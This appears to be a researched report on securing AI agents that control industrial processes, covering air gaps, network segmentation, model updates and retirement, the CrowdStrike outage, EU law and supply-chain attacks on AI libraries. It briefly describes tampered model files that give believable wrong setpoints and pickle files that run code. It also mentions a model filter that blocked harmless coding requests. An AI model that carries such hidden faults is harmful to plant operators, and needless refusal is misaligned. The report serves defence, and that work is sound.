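Stuxnet also spread from Natanz to roughly 100,000 computers around the world. Langner attributes this to contractors who took infected laptops to their other clients, some of whose networks may also have been isolated. He also found that Stuxnet exploited no unknown software flaws in the controllers. It used functions that the manufacturer had built in, so patching them would not have kept it out.

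### What an offline agent adds

An air gap helps protect a plant's AI agent by keeping outsiders away from its model, but people still have to bring files to the isolated computer regularly. If the factory replaces the tank's heater with a stronger one, the model's predictions drift because it learned from the old heater, and the supplier has to train a new model. Somebody exports recent readings from the historian, carries them out, and later returns with a model file. The software libraries that run the model also need security fixes, and one library may depend on dozens of others, so an update can include many packages. If the plant trains the model on site with data from other factories, somebody has to bring in that data too.

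Suppose the agent needs four new models a year, plus library updates and data exports every month. That adds 28 crossings a year, counting exports because a drive has to go in before it can bring data out. With 68 crossings instead of 40, the chance of an infection in the earlier example rises from about 8 to 13 percent. Combining the agent's deliveries into one trip a month would reduce it to about 10 percent. These figures assume that every crossing is equally risky, which is unlikely, since a supplier's model file on a new drive is probably safer than a contractor's old laptop.

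The USB port and the poorly protected computer behind it were there before the agent, so the route is inherited exposure. The agent causes it to be used more often. A tampered model file would be added exposure, because a plant without an agent does not load model files. The plant could also stop updating the agent, but the model would then grow less accurate and the libraries would have known flaws.

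### Checking what comes in

Many plants check each drive for malware at a scanning station, a separate computer near the entrance. NIST recommends scanning drives before and after use, and using another approved device for the scan when the destination is too old to run detection software. Scanners mainly find known malware. A scanning station would most likely have missed the early Stuxnet sample, which no antivirus company understood when it arrived in 2007. Model files are hard to check because they consist mostly of numbers, and a scanner cannot distinguish a harmful set from a good one. Laptops are even harder to check because each has a complete operating system.

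Signatures can show that a file came from the supplier and wasn't changed in transit. A simpler check uses a hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that changes if the file does. NIST recommends comparing hashes when files travel between, for example, the plant's owner and the company that built its control system. The hash has to reach the plant by a separate route, because anyone who can replace a file on a USB stick can also replace a hash stored beside it. Neither method shows that a file is harmless. Stuxnet's stolen certificates made it look legitimate. Some files also have no signature to check, which may be true of a PLC program that a contractor edited on site.

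A dedicated transfer machine replaces people's own drives. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) recommends such a machine for updates to security software. It sits in a buffer network between the office and the plant, downloads the updates and passes them on, so the plant's computers need no connection to the vendor. The same machine could deliver model files and libraries, and keep a record of each one. Because it connects to both the office and the plant, an intruder who takes it over can add malicious files to the next delivery. People may also bypass it. For example, a contractor called out at night to fix a stopped pump may plug a USB stick into the nearest working port. NIST therefore advises blocking ports that nobody needs, with epoxy if necessary.

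Guarding the USB ports is not enough, as Tofino's *How Stuxnet Spreads* argued. Plants need information from outside to function, and a modern control system has many paths to its controllers. The *Primary Stuxnet Advisory* from ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial-security team, listed USB devices, shared network folders and project files as ways Stuxnet spread. Once malware is inside, the damage depends largely on how the network is laid out.

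### How plant networks became flat

A flat network has no internal barriers, so one compromised machine can reach all the others. Few plants planned to have one. Controllers used to communicate with their instruments over a fieldbus, a small dedicated network often limited to fewer than 255 devices. Newer designs increasingly use Ethernet, the ordinary cabling of office networks, and Langner warned that this makes field equipment easier to attack. Ethernet also makes it very easy to add connections, since an installer can plug a machine into the nearest socket and a manager who wants production figures needs only one more cable.

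Separating the machines again is harder because their network addresses are often written into PLC programs and SCADA screens. If an engineer moves a device to a different part of the network, somebody has to find and change its address everywhere it appears and then test everything, probably while the plant is stopped.

CISA writes that OT networks have long embraced segmentation, the division of a network into zones with controlled crossings. Many plants in operation fall short of this, though it may be a fair description of how engineers design them. CISA adds that people can bridge air gaps, misconfigure barriers and write access rules that are too permissive. Tofino traced Stuxnet's possible paths through a model plant and noted that real plants are typically much less secure. The private mobile network that the attackers in Poland crossed to reach the smaller heating plant was also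 flat.

### What one compromised machine can reach

Suppose a dosing unit beside the example tank pumps acid into the factory's wastewater to neutralise it. The tank and the dosing unit each have a PLC and a SCADA computer. They share an engineering workstation, the historian and the agent's computer, which makes seven machines in total. A contractor arrives to service the acid pump and plugs in a laptop, not knowing it is infected.

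On a flat network, the contractor's laptop can contact all seven machines. It can send a setpoint of 60 to the tank's PLC, although the contractor came to work on a pump on the other side of the wall.

Now suppose that firewalls divide the network into a tank zone, a dosing zone and a shared zone, and block all traffic between zones except five permitted connections. Each SCADA computer can send readings to the historian, the agent's computer can send setpoints to the tank's SCADA computer, and the engineering workstation can open both PLCs.

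| Compromised machine | Can contact directly, flat network | Can contact directly, segmented network |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's laptop at the dosing unit | All seven machines | Dosing PLC and SCADA computer |
| Tank's SCADA computer | The other six | Tank PLC; historian, to send readings |
| Agent's computer | The other six | Historian and engineering workstation; tank's SCADA computer, to send setpoints |
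| Engineering workstation | The other six | Historian and agent's computer; both PLCs |

The barriers give the tank good protection from the laptop but poor protection from the engineering workstation, which is there to change both PLCs. A careful operator would open those two crossings only while an engineer is working.

An attacker can also move through the network one machine at a time. Malware on the laptop might take over the dosing unit's SCADA computer, use its permitted connection to attack the historian, and go on from there to the agent's computer and the tank. Each break-in takes time and gives the staff another chance to notice. The firewalls don't stop false readings, because a compromised SCADA computer can send them to the historian over its permitted connection.

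### Zones, conduits and zero trust

IEC 62443, an international series of standards for industrial control system security, calls such groups of equipment "zones" and the controlled crossings between them "conduits". Equipment belongs in the same zone if it has similar security needs. The owner assesses the risk to each zone and sets a target security level, from 1 (accidental misuse) to 4 (skilled attackers with extensive resources). The protections for the zone and its conduits then have to match that level.

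In the factory, this means that if the agent can change the tank's setpoint, its computer should meet the security level the owner chose for the tank, because a weakness in the computer could let an attacker change the setpoint. Whoever installed the computer may have treated it as office equipment because it looks like office equipment.

Machines inside a zone often still trust each other. Zero trust, an approach from office IT, removes that trust. Defenders assume an intruder is already inside and check each access request by who is asking, in what circumstances and at what risk. CISA's April 2026 guide, written with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State, adapts the approach to OT. The agencies consider it neither reasonable nor feasible to transfer office methods wholesale, and they insist on emergency access through special accounts that staff monitor closely.

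Much of the advice concerns the connections between zones. Remote users should enter through a jump host, a hardened computer that is the only way in and requires a second proof of identity. Data should mostly flow out of the plant, with as few inward connections as possible. Every zone should be able to keep its process running when the others are unavailable, so the tank needs a fallback setpoint in case the shared zone goes down.

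The guide also recommends microsegmentation, which sets much tighter boundaries and can limit an account to reading or writing a single value in a PLC. The agent's account could then change the tank's temperature setpoint but not the PID gains or the acid pump. Somebody who stole the account could still set the temperature to 60, but could do little else. Many old controllers cannot enforce such permissions, so the agencies suggest protections in the network around them.

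Owners who already follow IEC 62443 would not have to start again. Nozomi Networks' *Zero Trust in OT* recounts that the International Society of Automation published a paper in August 2024 on how its existing standards can meet zero-trust goals. All of this is expert advice, without measurements of how many attacks it would prevent. CISA acknowledges that segmentation also has dangers, since staff who cut off part of a network during an incident can stop production or cause a safety problem.

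### An agent that needs data from many zones

An agent that saves energy usually does better with more data. The tank's agent could use the room temperature from the building's heating system, the production schedule from the office and the current electricity price. If the factory later has it manage heat for the whole site, it will need readings from the boilers and every heated process. These readings could also help security, because the measurements the agent uses to check for a forged temperature should ideally come from different zones.

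Suppose the site has twelve zones and the agent reads from the controllers in each. With Modbus and similar protocols, reading a value means sending a request to the device, so the agent's computer needs a connection into every zone. Unless something filters the messages, each connection can also carry write commands. Somebody also has to maintain the rules that allow these connections, and after repeated faults caused by missing rules, a technician may well allow the agent's computer to contact everything. An intruder who takes over that computer can then reach all twelve zones, much as on a flat network.

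The usual reply is that the agent can get the data it needs without connecting to each zone. Each zone can send its readings out to a broker, a server in a buffer zone, where the agent collects them. This requires twelve outward crossings and no inward ones. For stronger protection, each crossing can use a data diode, whose hardware passes data in only one direction, instead of a firewall. The security company DataFlowX interprets CISA's December 2025 guidance on AI in OT as favouring this push-based or brokered transfer.

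The reply seems right about reach, but a diode does not make the data trustworthy. It passes false readings as easily as true ones, and would have passed Stuxnet's recorded values. The broker also becomes a valuable target. Unless each zone signs its own data, an intruder there could falsify readings from all twelve zones at once and defeat the agent's comparisons. A diode gives the sender no confirmation that a reading arrived, so the sender has to repeat important ones. This is a small inconvenience for an agent that acts every few minutes or hours.

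An agent that only advises can run outside the control zones. Its model files, libraries and training data then never have to enter them, which removes the 28 extra crossings a year. Only the setpoint has to come back, and an operator can type it in. If the agent has write access, the factory needs at least one inward crossing, but it can build that crossing to accept only a single number for a single tank.

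## The added-risk view: updates

A crossing that accepts only one number for one tank keeps an intruder away from the acid pump, but the number still comes from the agent. The added-risk view starts from the fact that the agent will change. Engineers design a plant to change slowly and test each change before they rely on it, while an AI agent brings in parts that change faster than the plant can test them. These parts also need routes into the plant that it wouldn't have without an agent, such as deliveries of model files or a connection to a provider's service. An attacker could use these routes, but an update can also cause harm without an attacker. If a new version of the tank's model proposes 69 °C on cold mornings, it spoils the batch whether somebody tampered with it or the supplier trained it badly.

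### Who decides each change

The model, the software around it and the plant itself can all change, and different people decide when.

For a model that runs on the factory's own computer, the supplier decides when to train a new version and the operator decides whether to install it. The operator will almost certainly notice the change, since somebody has to bring the file in. A hosted model runs on the provider's computers and is used over the internet, so the provider decides when to retire it. According to its *Model deprecations* page, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a Claude language model. It announces each retirement on that page and emails customers who are using the model. If the factory bought its agent from a supplier, the supplier probably holds the account and gets the email. Some cloud platforms that offer the same models set their own retirement dates,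 so two factories could lose the same model on different days.

The software around the model collects the readings, formats them for the model, checks the answer and sends the setpoint. The agent's supplier writes some of this software, others write the libraries it uses, and the provider of a hosted model controls the format of requests. In October 2026 Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's answers, from the newest version of its interface. An engineer who wanted a repeatable controller would turn this setting down, but a request to the new version that includes it now gets an error. Even on older versions of the interface, newer models reject any value except the default. An operator would learn of such a change from the release notes or when the agent stopped working.

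In its guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA suggests contracts that spell out a product's AI features and let the operator decide when they are on. CISA also wants suppliers to tell customers if they find the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

The operator makes many changes to the plant without considering the agent, and other changes, such as ageing insulation, happen on their own. As an example of drift, suppose the agent has learned that the tank needs 36 minutes to warm from 74 °C to 80 °C, and starts heating it 36 minutes before the morning shift. The factory then switches to a liquid that needs a quarter more heat per degree. The same heater now needs 45 minutes, so the tank is only at about 79 °C when the shift begins.

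Drift happens without notice, so the operator has to find it by comparing the agent's predictions with what happens. In this example, the gap between 36 and 45 minutes would reveal it. CISA recommends setting safe operating bounds that can show drift, changes to the model and security problems. But comparing predictions with results misses changes in what the process requires. If the new liquid spoils below 75 °C, running at the agent's proposed 74 °C ruins every batch, but its forecasts of temperature and power may still be accurate, so somebody has to tell the agent about the new limit.

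### Test again or fall behind

An updated agent may behave differently, so the plant has to test it before letting it act again. Leaving the agent alone avoids the tests but leaves known flaws and drift uncorrected. CISA recommends continuously refining models with new plant data and validating them in simulation before deployment, so correcting drift requires another round of testing.

Suppose the factory replaces the tank's agent with one built on a hosted language model. If the controller serves for 20 years and the provider offers each model for two, the factory will go through about ten models. At three weeks of testing per model, that adds up to about 30 weeks. The first week's tests run against a simulated tank, the second week's use a spare PLC connected to the simulator, and the third week's run on the real tank with an operator approving every setpoint. CISA recommends roughly this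 order, from quick, simple tests to realistic equipment and only then the live plant.

Thirty weeks in 20 years is less than 3 percent of the time, which most plants could tolerate. But the estimate is optimistic because providers rarely offer a model for as long as two years. The table gives examples from Anthropic and OpenAI. It counts each model's life from the date in its name, which may be slightly earlier than its release.

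| Model | Provider | Date in name | Last day | Life in months | Notice in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 13 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 3 | Anthropic | March 2024 | 20 April 2026 | 25 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 | 6 |
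| o3 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 | 3 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | OpenAI | August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 | 3 |

OpenAI says it gives at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months' for specialised variants. It gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, without stating a reason. Preview models may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Anthropic guarantees that its newest models will stay available for about a year, and says on its support pages that it has deprecated most models around a year after release.

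At 14 months per model, the factory uses about 17 models in 20 years and spends 51 weeks testing them. But it can't start using a model on the day of its release. If tests, approvals and the wait for a quiet period take four months, each model is in use for only ten months, and the factory needs 24 models and 72 weeks of testing.

The notice period may be a bigger problem than the total. With sixty days' notice, three weeks of testing leaves less than six weeks to fix any problems found. A three-week test in May also provides little evidence of how the agent will heat the tank in January.

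Providers may also retire the tools that a plant uses for testing. OpenAI will close Evals, its service for testing models, and Agent Builder, its tool for assembling agents, on 30 November 2026. A factory that kept its tests in Evals has to move them before it can assess the next model. Fine-tuned models, which customers have trained further on their own data, are retired along with the model they were based on. OpenAI is also closing self-serve fine-tuning, and from 6 January 2027 even active customers cannot create new versions that way. A factory that fine-tuned an OpenAI model on its own records may therefore have to start again with another method.

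So far these retirement schedules affect few, if any, working control loops. Google's cooling system used the company's own models, and Yokogawa's algorithm at Yokkaichi is a small, purpose-built controller. Language-model agents in industry mostly do engineering and planning work. Retirement will become a serious problem for plant control if suppliers build controllers on the same hosted models.

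The software around the model creates a different testing load. If the agent's libraries need security fixes every month and each fix gets the full three-week test, the factory spends 36 weeks a year on testing. No plant will do that. Plants will instead test small changes for less time, giving a new model three weeks and a library fix perhaps an afternoon. This is sensible as long as somebody can tell which changes are small.

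Leaving the agent without updates may also be getting more dangerous. In POWER, Simonovich of Siemens Energy claimed that AI can now discover and exploit a flaw within 15 minutes, while companies that run critical infrastructure take months to discover an incident and recover. He wants every step of patching to be faster, including checking that a patch works with the real process. Siemens Energy supplies equipment and services to these companies, and his 15-minute figure is for an attack that faces none of the barriers a well-segmented plant would have. His advice still makes the dilemma harder, since faster patching leaves less time for tests.

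### Version pinning

Version pinning keeps a model or software component at one tested version until the operator chooses to change it. For a model on the factory's own computer, the operator stores the model file, the libraries and the settings together, records a hash of each, and blocks automatic updates. If the hashes still match a year later, the factory is running what it tested. The operator can also keep a copy of the previous version and return to it if a new one behaves badly.

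With a hosted model, pinning means naming an exact version in each request. Some names point to the newest version, while others include a date and refer to one fixed version. An agent that requests a dated version will not switch when a newer model is released. But the factory doesn't have the model file and so cannot compute its hash, which means it has to trust the provider's label. The pin also lasts only until the model's retirement date, after which requests fail, and a provider can withdraw its service sooner for its own reasons. OpenAI sometimes sells dedicated capacity for continued access to a retired model. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models and hopes to make old ones available again at some point, but that doesn't help a factory whose model is retired in the middle of a batch.

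A failed request could leave the tank at the wrong temperature without anyone noticing. Suppose the agent lowers the setpoint to 74 °C for the night and the provider retires the model at midnight. In the morning, the agent gets an error when it should raise the setpoint to 80 °C. The PLC keeps the last value it received, so the tank stays at 74 °C and the shift starts late. CISA tells owners to have a failsafe that returns an AI-controlled process to traditional automation or manual control. Here, a PLC rule could restore 80 °C when the agent has not sent a valid setpoint for an hour.

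Pinning makes some faults easier to trace. If the model and its software have not changed since the last test, a sudden loss of accuracy probably comes from the plant or its sensors. If operators introduce a new model and a new liquid in the same week, they can't easily tell which one caused a problem.

Pinning a model to one version cannot stop drift, because the plant changes while the model stays fixed. A pinned library also keeps any flaws that researchers have found since it was tested. Pinning one component doesn't stop others from updating themselves. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike content update crashed Windows computers even at companies that had pinned an older version of its sensor software.

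### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

CrowdStrike, a security company, sells the Falcon sensor, a program that watches computers for signs of an intruder. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent the Windows version a small file of new detection rules. Computers that loaded the file crashed, though no attacker was involved. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later, but by then it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft* (Doan and Day, 2024).

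Some of the crashed computers were in factories. Jin and Sriram (2024), in *Tesla halted some production lines due to global IT outage*, cited a Business Insider report that Tesla had stopped lines in Texas and Nevada, and an internal email that listed "manufacturing devices" among the affected machines. Mercedes-Benz said the outage had partially affected its global production network (DW, 2024). Neither company had decided to change anything that morning. Nor had Microsoft, which stressed in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that this was not a Microsoft incident.

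CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traced the crash to a missing input. Rules of this type could refer to 21 pieces of information about activity on the computer, but the sensor supplied only 20. Earlier rules accepted any value for the 21st, so the sensor never tried to read it. One of the new rules required a specific value, which made the sensor read past the end of its list and caused an error that it could not handle. Because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed the whole computer.

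CrowdStrike ran 12 automated test cases on this type of rule, but all of them had a wildcard in the 21st place. The rule type also passed a stress test in March, and four sets of rules then worked in the field. The program that checked new rules assumed that the sensor would supply all 21 items. A plant could make a similar mistake with an agent if it tests only normal operation and never, for example, a cold start in winter.

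Pinning the sensor to an older version protected customers only if that version predated 7.11, from February 2024. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) explained that customers could keep the program one or two releases behind the newest, but this setting did not cover detection rules, which arrived separately. The AI models inside the sensor came with the program, so customers could hold those back. CrowdStrike classed the file that crashed their computers as configuration data. An agent has similar files, such as tables of limits or the written instructions for a language model, and these can still change if a factory pins only the model.

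The file that caused the outage was in circulation for little more than an hour. By 29 July, ten days later, about 99 percent of Windows sensors were online again. After the outage, CrowdStrike added staged releases, in which a small group of computers gets new rules first, and gave customers control over when and where the rules install.

The case is limited evidence for the added-risk view, for two reasons. The factories did not need an AI agent to be affected, so their exposure was inherited. A crash is also easy to notice, whereas a bad update to the tank's agent may be harder to spot if it produces believable setpoints a few degrees too low. The case does show that a change can pass a supplier's tests, look too minor for the customer to review, and reach a factory that thought it controlled its updates.

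### What EU law requires

Two EU laws will affect how suppliers update and change agents, but their main duties for these products do not apply yet. One is the *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which sets security requirements for hardware and software sold in the EU. NASK's *EU Regulation 2024/2847* (2024) gives 11 December 2027 as the date from which the Act applies. Manufacturers will have to provide security updates for at least five years, according to *About the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) (Proposal)*, a summary by the law firm Hannes Snellman. A controller used for 20 years could outlast that minimum by 15 years.

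The annex of the Act, which Springlex reproduces, calls for automatic security updates by default "where applicable". This is sensible for a phone, but in a plant an automatic update could restart a computer in the middle of a batch or install a version of the agent that nobody on site has tested. The phrase "where applicable" lets manufacturers leave automatic updates off in industrial products, and a factory should check the default setting before it connects a product.

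The Act probably covers only some hosted models. It counts remote processing as part of a product only if the manufacturer designed it or had it designed, and the product needs it to perform one of its functions. If the agent's supplier runs its own model in its own cloud, the Act probably covers that model. It probably doesn't cover a general-purpose model that the supplier rents from another company, though other EU rules apply to cloud services. In both cases, a duty to fix security flaws does not oblige anyone to keep an old model available.

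The second law, the AI Act, applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems. These include AI that serves as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, so an agent at a district heating plant could qualify, but the tank's energy-saving agent probably would not. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets the Act's requirements, and must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification. If a system keeps learning in use, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. This exception could cover routine retraining against drift.

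The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed these duties. The National Law Review reported that the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in critical infrastructure, moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, the postponed duties include conformity assessments, and the new date for AI embedded in regulated products is 2 August 2028. The EU plans to write most of the requirements for AI in machinery into its machinery rules by then.

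A small security fix would probably not count as a substantial modification, so the two laws need not conflict over ordinary patches. Replacing the model is more likely to count. If it does, a new conformity assessment would have to be finished within the provider's two-month retirement notice.

### The inheritance side's reply

Someone who holds the inheritance view can answer that plants have had this problem for decades and that the agent is only one more component to patch. Plants already delay updates to Windows computers because each one needs testing and often a restart. SiliconANGLE (2024) noted after the CrowdStrike outage that many systems that manage physical equipment run on Windows, and that more than a quarter of the 1,181 flaws on CISA's list of known exploited flaws were in Windows-based systems. It blamed the added risk on OT's aversion to change and the long life of industrial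 equipment. For software that no longer gets patches, Simonovich recommends the familiar remedies of firewalls, segmentation and lists of approved programs, all of which also work for an agent's computer.

The reply seems right for the software around the model. A flaw in a Python library is much like a flaw in a SCADA program, and the same test bench and maintenance schedule can handle both. The main difference is the number of updates.

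Even drift has a precedent in conventional control. A PID controller tuned for one liquid may respond badly to another until engineers retune it. But a PID loop keeps measuring and correcting its error, so a poorly tuned one usually still brings the tank to its setpoint, though it may do so slowly or overshoot first. The agent chooses the setpoint, and nothing in the loop corrects a bad choice.

The reply is weaker when the update is a new model. A patch to the PLC's login page does not change the heating formula, so engineers can test the login and run a short check on everything else. Retraining can change the agent's answer for every combination of temperature, price and schedule, so results from the old model do not carry over. The plant can still reuse the same test cases.

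The retirement of a hosted model differs from the end of support for ordinary software. Computers running Windows 10 kept working after Microsoft ended its ten years of support, and a plant that cannot upgrade in time can keep using them behind a firewall while it prepares. A retired hosted model stops working on a date the provider chooses, so the plant has to switch to a new model or run without one, even if it has not finished testing. It can avoid this risk by choosing a model that runs on its own computers, but it would then have to deliver and test updates itself.

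## The added-risk view: suppliers and software components

An agent relies on other outsiders besides the provider of a hosted model. It contains software from dozens of authors. A hosted agent also needs other companies' computers to be running while it works, whereas a PLC would still hold the tank at 80 °C if its manufacturer closed. Somebody may tamper with the software or computers that an agent depends on, or they may be unavailable when the agent needs them.

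### What the agent depends on

An accelerator is a chip, usually a graphics processor, that does a neural network's arithmetic quickly. Its driver is the software that lets the operating system use it. Model-serving software loads the model file and answers the agent's requests. Tool connectors link a language model to systems it can use, such as the historian or the SCADA server. The table lists these parts from the bottom up, with their effects on a tank whose agent has write access.

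| Part | If somebody tampers with it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator driver | Control of the agent's whole computer, including the outgoing setpoint | The model runs slowly or not at all |
| Model-serving software | A proposal of 74 °C can become 69 °C before it reaches the agent | No new setpoints |
| Open-source libraries | Foreign code runs with the agent's permissions and can copy its PLC password | No effect until somebody reinstalls the agent, which then fails to start |
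| Model file | Believable but wrong setpoints, perhaps only on cold mornings | No new setpoints until somebody restores a copy |
| Tool connectors | The agent reads a false temperature, or the PLC gets a number the model did not choose | The agent cannot read or cannot act |
| Cloud host | An intruder can read the plant's data and change the model's answers | No new setpoints |
| Vendor's remote access | An intruder can do whatever the vendor's engineers can | Nobody repairs or retrains the agent |

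Few agents need all seven. The tank's small optimiser could run on an ordinary processor without an accelerator, a connector or a cloud host.

If a component is missing, the tank usually stays at its last setpoint, but a tampered component can change that setpoint. A connector that stops delivering readings but can still send setpoints is a more awkward case, because the agent may keep acting on an old temperature. The agent should therefore stop sending setpoints once its readings are out of date.

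SCADA servers also depend on drivers, libraries and remote support, so much of this exposure predates agents, although an agent usually adds to it. *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms* summarised a 2025 SANS survey, sponsored by the security vendor OPSWAT, in which half of the industrial incidents began with unauthorised outside access, often through third-party remote maintenance. The SANS Institute has warned that integrators and vendors hold trusted access to many plants, so compromising one supplier can give an attacker leverage over dozens of owners. A company that retrains agents for fifty factories would be an attractive target for the same reason.

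### Model files that run code

Some model file formats can carry instructions as well as numbers. Python's built-in format for saving objects, called pickle, stores the steps for rebuilding an object, and those steps can include running functions. Loading the file carries out these steps, so whoever wrote the file can run their own code on the computer that loads it. Researchers used pickle widely because it can save almost any object with one command.

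Newer formats such as safetensors hold only a model's numbers and a description of how they are arranged. Since early 2025, PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, has blocked most functions by default when it loads a pickle file, though users can turn this protection off. A factory can refuse model files in formats that can run code.

This removes one of the two dangers, but a file that contains only numbers can still hold a model that proposes 69 °C on cold mornings.

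### How a poisoned library spreads

Most Python libraries come from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public site where anyone can publish. Much of the malware there arrives in new packages with misleading names. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a more dangerous method, in which attackers add malware to a package that many people already use. The malware steals passwords and access keys from the computers that install it. Some of those computers belong to developers of other packages, whose keys let the attackers add malware to those packages too.

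In March 2026 this happened to LiteLLM, a library that lets a program use language models from many providers through one interface. An agent built on a hosted language model might well include it. Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to 19 March, when attackers compromised Trivy, a tool developers use to look for security flaws. Poisoned versions of LiteLLM appeared on 24 March, and of telnyx, another Python package, on 27 March.

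PyPI blocked the bad LiteLLM versions after 2 hours and 32 minutes. By then there had been more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI estimated that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations were fetching the newest version instead of a pinned one. The number of affected computers is probably smaller than the download count, because automated systems often install the same package repeatedly.

Attackers compromised LiteLLM again on 21 October. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026), the malicious version stayed on PyPI for 104 minutes. It stole cloud logins and keys for AI services, and its code ran whenever Python started, even in programs that didn't use LiteLLM. Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise*, also found that it could load more code from a remote computer. If it were installed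 on the tank agent's computer, that would let an attacker send setpoints.

Attackers have also hit tools used to build AI models and run agents. Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published* (2026) reported that attackers took over the publisher's account and published two malicious versions of PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, on 30 April. Paganini's *Malicious PyTorch Lightning update hits AI supply chain security* (2026) noted that the code ran as soon as a developer imported the library. This could affect even a factory that never installs PyTorch Lightning, because if its agent's supplier trains models on an infected computer, an attacker could alter a model before the supplier signs it, and the factory's checks would accept the file.

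The other tool, Tensorlake, runs AI agents in isolated environments, and its development kit carried malware on 8 October. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) reports that the kit averaged about 12,000 downloads a week and that the malware was detected after about 11 minutes, which suggests that only a dozen or so infected copies were downloaded before then. The malware ran during installation, outside the isolated environments, so they would not have protected a plant that relied on Tensorlake to contain its agent.

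It is unclear whether any of these attacks reached a plant. In August the security firm Hudson Rock linked data stolen through the March attack to 2,488 corporate domains, and Help Net Security named AWS, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce among them. Samsung runs factories, but a corporate domain does not show which of a company's computers lost data. The thieves were after logins, and there is no evidence in these cases that anyone used LiteLLM to change a physical process.

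How a factory installs software greatly affects its chance of installing a compromised version. If a compromised version of LiteLLM is available for 104 minutes, a factory that downloads the newest version once a month, at a random moment, has about a 1 in 400 chance of installing it. A factory whose system rebuilds the agent from the newest packages every hour will almost certainly install it.

### Hashes, signatures and bills of materials

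PyPI recommends a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package a program needs. The installer then rejects any file whose hash differs. PyPI also recommends a waiting period, so that the installer ignores anything published in, for example, the past three days. Both LiteLLM attacks were over within three hours. But a waiting period helps only if somebody else finds the malware first. It also delays urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises combining it with scans for known flaws.

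Signatures gave little protection in the October attack on LiteLLM. After the March attack, its developers had begun signing their container images, which package the software ready to run, and had restricted publishing to one account tied to an office laptop. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, they temporarily widened release rights the week of the October attack so that two engineers could deliver fixes every day. The attacker used three engineers' stolen access tokens to run the official release process on a copy of the project whose name differed from the real one by a hyphen, and the process signed the tampered packages.

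The developers first suspected a recently patched software flaw. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) later attributed the token theft to a leaked key that nobody had revoked. The container image's build record gave the name with the extra hyphen, so a customer who checked where the software came from, as well as whether it was signed, could have noticed.

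A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a list of the components in a product and their versions. With a current SBOM for the agent, the factory could have checked within minutes on 21 October whether the agent included LiteLLM 1.107.0. Without one, it would have had to ask the agent's supplier, who might have had to ask others. CISA advises plants to request an SBOM and to ask where the models in a product run. It considers the minimum contents the same for AI as for other software, but notes that a G7 working group has discussed additions. For the tank, it would be useful to add the model file's hash, who trained the model and on what data. The SBOM also has to match what is running, which it won't if the agent fetches new libraries each time it starts.

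If the factory finds the bad version, it should remove it and change every password stored on the computer, including the agent's PLC login, because the malware may already have copied them. It should isolate the computer before changing the passwords. Mishcon de Reya reported that the Tensorlake malware could, in some circumstances, wipe a user's files when somebody revoked a stolen token.

### Outages and withdrawn service

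If a plant loses its link to the cloud, only that plant is affected, and a second connection through another phone company prevents most such losses. A second connection doesn't help during a cloud outage, which can affect every customer in a region. A cloud host that meets a promise of 99.9 percent availability can still be down for almost nine hours a year. The plant normally gets the same model back after either kind of failure, but if a supplier withdraws the service, the plant may have to find another model and test it for three weeks.

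Anthropic released its language model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and disabled it three days later, after the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on 12 June. It took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models kept working.

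Access returned on 1 July, after 19 days. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic promised to restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible, but gave no date. The restored service had a new misuse filter that blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding. It sent blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. Few setpoint requests would look like hacking, but an agent that helps engineers debug a PLC program could have its requests sent to a model the factory had never tested.

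No careful plant operator would have given Fable 5 write access within three days of its release. But a similar order could apply to a model that a plant has used for a year, and a notice period in the contract would not prevent it.

A commercial dispute put Cursor users at risk of losing access to OpenAI's models through the programming tool, which offers models from several companies. After SpaceX bought Cursor, OpenAI gave notice on 28 August that it would stop supplying its models on 12 November. The 76 days were the longest notice its contract with Cursor provided. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI said that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, and that the contract allowed it to cancel within a limited time after a change of ownership.

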